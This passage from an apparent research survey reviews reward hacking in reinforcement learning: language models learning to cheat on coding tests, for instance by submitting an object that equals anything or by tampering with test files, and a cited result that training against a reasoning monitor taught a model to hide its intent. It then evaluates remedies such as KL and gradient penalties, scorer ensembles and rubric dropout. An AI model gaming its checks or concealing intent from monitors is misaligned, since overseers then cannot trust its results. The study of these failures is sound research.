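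Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The model misbehaved more on other tests as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the spread of misbehaviour depends on what the model associates with cheating, not only on the cheating itself. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts.

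In other experiments, the spread was limited. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating at coding tasks gave no misaligned answers on the main test, although an internal feature linked to a toxic persona became more active. In Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks raised a model's cheating from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding problems, but only slightly on two other sets of tasks. Training the model beforehand to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, did not prevent the increase. Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intent.

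A model may learn what its grader accepts well before it cheats often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) asked coding models throughout training whether a given solution was right, whether the tests would pass it, and why. The models' answers improved before cheating became common and predicted how much they would cheat later. In one example, a model submitted an object that evaluates as equal to anything. In its reasoning at step 40, the model treated this as a valid solution. By step 140, it stated that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

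Beigi and colleagues also found that model versions with more of this knowledge misbehaved more on unrelated tests. The knowledge and the misbehaviour could both increase as training goes on, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Blocking the related directions in the model's internal activity reduced cheating, which is better evidence that the knowledge contributes to the cheating itself.

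All of these experiments used test code as the grader, so they don't show whether exploiting a learned scorer has the same effect. The effect might be weaker, because Jose and Stastny's result suggests that a model has to associate its exploit with bad behaviour, and some ways of raising a judge's score, such as adding bullet points, are common in honest writing. Deceiving a user for a better rating is closer to cheating on a test, so it may be more likely to have the effect.

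Studies of simulated users come closest to answering this question, but they mainly measure the harmful behaviour that training rewarded, not whether it spreads to other tasks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models with simulated users they could exploit, using a language model to supply the reward. Earlier safety training made the models less harmful in some environments and more harmful in others, depending on how the environment was designed.

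## What limits the damage from optimising against a flawed scorer?

Engineers can block a flaw once they have found it, but Lyu and colleagues' policies needed only 10 or 20 more steps to exploit a different one. Other remedies try to limit the harm from undiscovered flaws by restricting how the policy can change, making the scoring more cautious, retraining the scorer during the run, or changing the rubric.

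### What a KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where the scorer should be most accurate because it learned from similar responses. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much this helps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In some runs, the reward was a score from 1 to 5 given by a small LLM judge that had the right answer. In others, it came from an automatic check of the answer and its format. The table gives accuracy on test problems, which does not depend on the judge's scores.

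| Training | 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 1.5 billion, judge | 0.5 billion, automatic check | 1.5 billion, automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

When the larger model trained on the judge's scores, its accuracy collapsed without a KL penalty but not with one. The smaller model produced answers full of extra brackets and HTML tags, to which the judge wrongly gave high scores. But when the reward was an automatic check, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

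This fits what developers do. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open-weight language models, dropped the KL penalty for tasks with automatic checks. The team behind Kimi, another open-weight family, kept it because it makes training more stable.

A KL penalty also can't separate good responses from tricks that get the same score, because responses with equal scores keep their original ratio under the penalty. If 90% of the reference policy's accepted answers are right and 10% are tricks, the penalty pulls the policy back towards that mix, which is harmful if training would otherwise have improved it. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% for this reason.

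### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

The gradient penalty in the table is based on the idea that many tricks for fooling a scorer are fragile. An answer that fools a judge with an odd pattern of brackets may lose its high score if one bracket changes, but slightly rewording a good explanation should hardly change its quality. A sharp peak in the score is therefore a sign of error. Ackermann and colleagues subtract γ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where ∇J is the policy gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards policies whose score barely changes when their parameters do.

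The method needs a second gradient, computed at slightly shifted parameters. In one set of runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

The gradient penalty also did best in a chat experiment. A model with 3 billion parameters beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with it, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. However, the maths results are better evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training the chat scorer and judged the final policies, so the chat experiment can't reveal mistakes in GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences.

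Some flaws lie in flat regions of the score rather than at sharp peaks. If a scorer consistently prefers longer answers, small changes to a long answer hardly affect its score, so the penalty won't push the policy away from long answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such a region, though they did not see this happen. Their proof assumes continuous actions, such as motor commands, so it doesn't cover text.

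Ackermann and colleagues also tested resetting the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this is equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is the penalty strength, so *i* rounds multiply it by exp(ir/β), the same as one round with β/*i*. In practice, a model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons on Reddit summaries with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference, and no fixed penalty strength did as well as the resets. They attribute this to long training between resets, which gave the policy time to settle in a flatter region. The gold evaluator in this experiment had also labelled the scorer's training data.

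### Penalising changes in what the policy visits

Small changes in action can lead to very different states, as with the two robots that steer one degree apart. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average over the new policy's steps of

(new frequency / reference frequency) − 1.

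KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference policy's, so it penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy less than χ² divergence does. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, that step counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

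gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each reward's gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, and *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the same policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8, and the new policy drops half of the reference policy's behaviour and does the other half twice as often, so χ² is 1. If the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With the same proxy gain and a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

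Nobody can count visits to every state in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator like GAIL's, which they have to train alongside the policy. They tested the penalties on the tasks they had used to check their definition of reward hacking.

| Task | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
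| Traffic control | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All figures are true rewards from the simulators, so the evaluation did not depend on the flawed proxy. In the insulin task, the KL penalty allowed the policy to give slightly less insulin at each step, which over time pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on visits prevented that. In the pandemic task, both penalties prevented the severe failure seen in unrestricted training but produced little of the possible improvement.

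These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found using the true reward. An engineer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess *r* to set the strength. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalising visits is the same as penalising actions, so this part of the method matters only for robots and agents that work over many steps.

### Stopping before the turn

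Karwowski and colleagues used their polytope to derive a rule for when to stop training. The engineer supplies θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector.

In the earlier triangle, where the robot divides its evening between washing dishes and putting them away, the proxy is 3x + y, so its vector has length √10, or 3.16. The angle between the proxy and the household's true reward is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 2.24. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit on the first climb but only 0.45 along the edge PQ, which is below the threshold. Training therefore stops at the edge, where the true reward is 4.29, and avoids the fall to 3. But for the household whose true reward is 2x − y, continuing along the edge would have raised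 the true reward to 6. That reward is also 45 degrees from the proxy, so the rule stops training at the same point for both households.

The guarantee depends on the angle θ. An engineer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 5 degrees would set the threshold at 0.28 and let training run to Q. With the correct angle, which Karwowski and colleagues could calculate because they had generated the true rewards, the rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate outside small simulations.

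Engineers who train language models usually stop training when a held-out evaluator's score peaks, or use a sign such as the self-internalization gap to decide when to stop. This takes fewer resources but has no guarantee.

### Several scorers instead of one

Engineers can also train several scorers and combine their scores cautiously. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to do this: taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The following example uses three invented scorers for the kitchen robot and sets λ to 0.5.

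| What the robot does | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the dishes | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Shuts them, dirty, in the cupboard | 12, 4, 5 | 7.0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Holds a picture of a tidy kitchen up to the camera | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

One scorer overrates the cupboard trick so much that the trick has a higher mean score than honest washing, but it scores lower under both cautious rules. All three scorers overrate the picture equally, so no rule rejects it.

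Coste and colleagues trained five scorers on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 attempts, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single scorer. With the flipped labels, optimising the mean of the five scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

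With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Four or five scorers worked about equally well, and three were noticeably worse. Training the extra scorers takes fairly little compute because they start from the same pretrained model, but with five scorers, every response must be scored five times.

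In these experiments, the gold evaluator also produced the labels, some of which were then randomly flipped. The scorers could therefore differ from it only through noise and imperfect learning, the errors an ensemble is best at removing. Human raters, however, can share a preference for long or confident answers, and five scorers that learn from the same raters will all learn it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but do not prevent some forms of reward hacking, because all the members make similar errors. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

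*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with *n* unbiased scorers, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the scorers share. If each scorer's independent error has a standard deviation of 1 and all of them overrate a certain trick by 0.5, averaging five scorers cuts that standard deviation to 0.45 and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.1, but the average still overrates the trick by 0.5.

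### Pessimism where data are thin

Scorers can give a response similar scores even when their training data contains nothing like it, because they share tendencies from pretraining. An engineer can guard against this by lowering the score when the training data contains few similar responses, for example by subtracting c/√n, where *n* is the number of similar responses and *c* sets the degree of caution.

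With *c* = 4, a response that scores 7 based on four similar examples drops to 7 − 2 = 5. It then ranks below a response that scores 6 based on 100 similar examples, which drops only to 6 − 0.4 = 5.6. For text, "similar" has to mean close in some embedding, so the choice of embedding matters as much as it does for behaviour scores. TOAD uses the same idea when it penalises driving routes far from the planner's choice.

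This caution also penalises good ideas that nobody has tried, because they too have few similar examples. And it doesn't protect against errors in plentiful data. If raters have preferred the longer answer in 10,000 comparisons, the scorer's preference for length is well supported, so the penalty is tiny.

### Penalising tricks that a program can detect

When engineers can detect a whole class of tricks, they can subtract points whenever the model uses one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several such measures in coding tasks where a language model can pass the tests by tampering with files. A program that compares the files before and after catches every case of tampering. Larger penalties reduced cheating on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

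The penalties were below 1 point and a successful cheat scored 1 before the penalty, so cheating still scored higher than failing honestly. Removing examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning worked better in the original tasks, where cheating stayed near zero throughout the run, as the exposure formula would predict. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable, lowered the true reward early in training, and the reward only partly recovered.

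These results concern test code, where a simple file comparison identifies the cheat, but no such program exists to detect false sentences that sound convincing.

### Keeping the scorer up to date

If people regularly compare the current policy's responses, the comparisons soon include any new trick the policy uses to raise its score. Raters mark the trick down, and the scorer learns to do the same. Christiano and colleagues found that this worked much better than collecting all the comparisons at the start. But each round needs new labels, and in later work the gains began to level off after three rounds. Raters also have to recognise the trick. If the policy has learned to mislead them, their new labels would make the problem worse.

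*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the scorer without new labels. Its scorer, R2M, reads each response together with the policy's hidden states, which Han and colleagues' scorer also used. After each policy update, R2M is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the responses it scored highest and lowest in each group, treating them as preferred and rejected. An extra term widens the gaps between scores within a group. Only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states change, so this adds little computation.

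They trained Llama-3-8B with GRPO and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 29.5% |
| Frozen, after extra training on labelled comparisons | 31.5% |
| Final layer updated during the run | 32.0% |
| R2M without updates | 25.6% |
| R2M | 35.6% |

The benchmark's judge was a GPT-4 model and the scorer came from the Llama family, so the evaluation was reasonably independent. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% with the original scorer to 78.6% with R2M. The policy's answers were 9% shorter than with the frozen scorer, so the gain is unlikely to have come from padding.

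Still, R2M is trained on its own rankings. If it wrongly ranks a flattering answer first, the update reinforces the mistake, and no outside information corrects it. The reward also depends on the policy's hidden states, so training could in principle shape them to raise the score. The benchmark gains show that neither problem outweighed the benefits in these runs, but they are weak evidence about much longer runs.

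### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric criterion such as "well organised" can apply to thousands of prompts, so a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy list gets credit for it at every step. In Yang and colleagues' medical and science runs, the gold score fell while the training judge's score rose. As a remedy, they propose Rubric Dropout, which excludes a random share *f* of each rubric's criteria from the score at each training step but always keeps at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge still marks the full rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

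On average, this only multiplies a response's advantage by 1 − *f* before GRPO rescales it, but it adds more noise when the advantage is concentrated in fewer criteria. Suppose one response beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. With *f* = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The reward for exploiting a single criterion is therefore less reliable. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

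The table gives the gold scores for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a much better policy than using dropout and continuing to train.

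Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. On medical prompts, dropping 60% did worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. The exact range is uncertain, since nearly every setting had only one run. Two runs of the 50% setting with a smaller policy scored 23.1% and 26.2%, a larger difference than any gain from dropout in the medical columns above. The science gains of six to seven points are more convincing. The gold evaluator came from a different company than the training judge, and it scored responses to prompts that the policy had not trained on.

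Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a numbered list and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the reward for the list disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout raised the gold score in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain is measured against the 23.1% run, and the earlier pair of runs in the same setting favoured ordinary dropout, by 26.2% to 25.1%.

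Random dropping also poses a problem for safety, because a criterion against telling a patient to stop taking a blood thinner would count only half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that engineers could exempt such criteria, but did not test this.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout can't supply criteria that a rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding missing criteria before training starts. A language model writes a bad response that meets every criterion in the rubric. In one example, the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the defect is serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer approves the new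 criteria. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. On one benchmark, the repaired rubrics averaged 4.7 criteria, compared with 4.4 for the initial rubrics, so the gain did not come from adding many more criteria.

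Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric methods. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method reached 22.8%. GPT-4.1 judged these results, and the study's standard verifier was the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so the two may make the same errors. *Rubric Armor* treats the results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because they compare the quality of finished policies and don't track a gold score through training.

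By default, a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, serves as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so a defect it can't recognise will survive every round. The method also needs many model calls per rubric, but it makes them only once, before training.

### Which remedies work together

The best-tested combination, from Coste and colleagues' experiments, is a cautious ensemble with a small KL penalty. With any method, an engineer can also stop training when an independent gold score peaks. An engineer could also repair rubrics before training and drop criteria during it, though the combined gain may be less than the sum of the separate gains. Resetting the reference policy makes most sense just after the scorer has learned from fresh labels, because the scorer should then be accurate near the new reference.

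Except for the KL penalty, most of the evidence for each remedy comes from the people who developed it.

None of these methods can correct for a quality that neither the scorer nor the evaluator measures. Suppose the household cares about the child's drawing, but the photographs show only the sink and worktops. The drawing won't affect the score from any member of an ensemble, or the judgements of raters who see new photographs. A model that repairs rubrics would add a criterion for the drawing only by chance. The gold evaluator will therefore count the task as a success even if the robot throws the drawing away.

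A KL penalty or a penalty on visits might happen to save the drawing if the reference policy left drawings alone. But engineers usually choose the strength of the penalty by looking at the gold score. If that score leaves out the drawing, they could weaken the penalty until the robot starts clearing paper off the table and still see no harm in the score.
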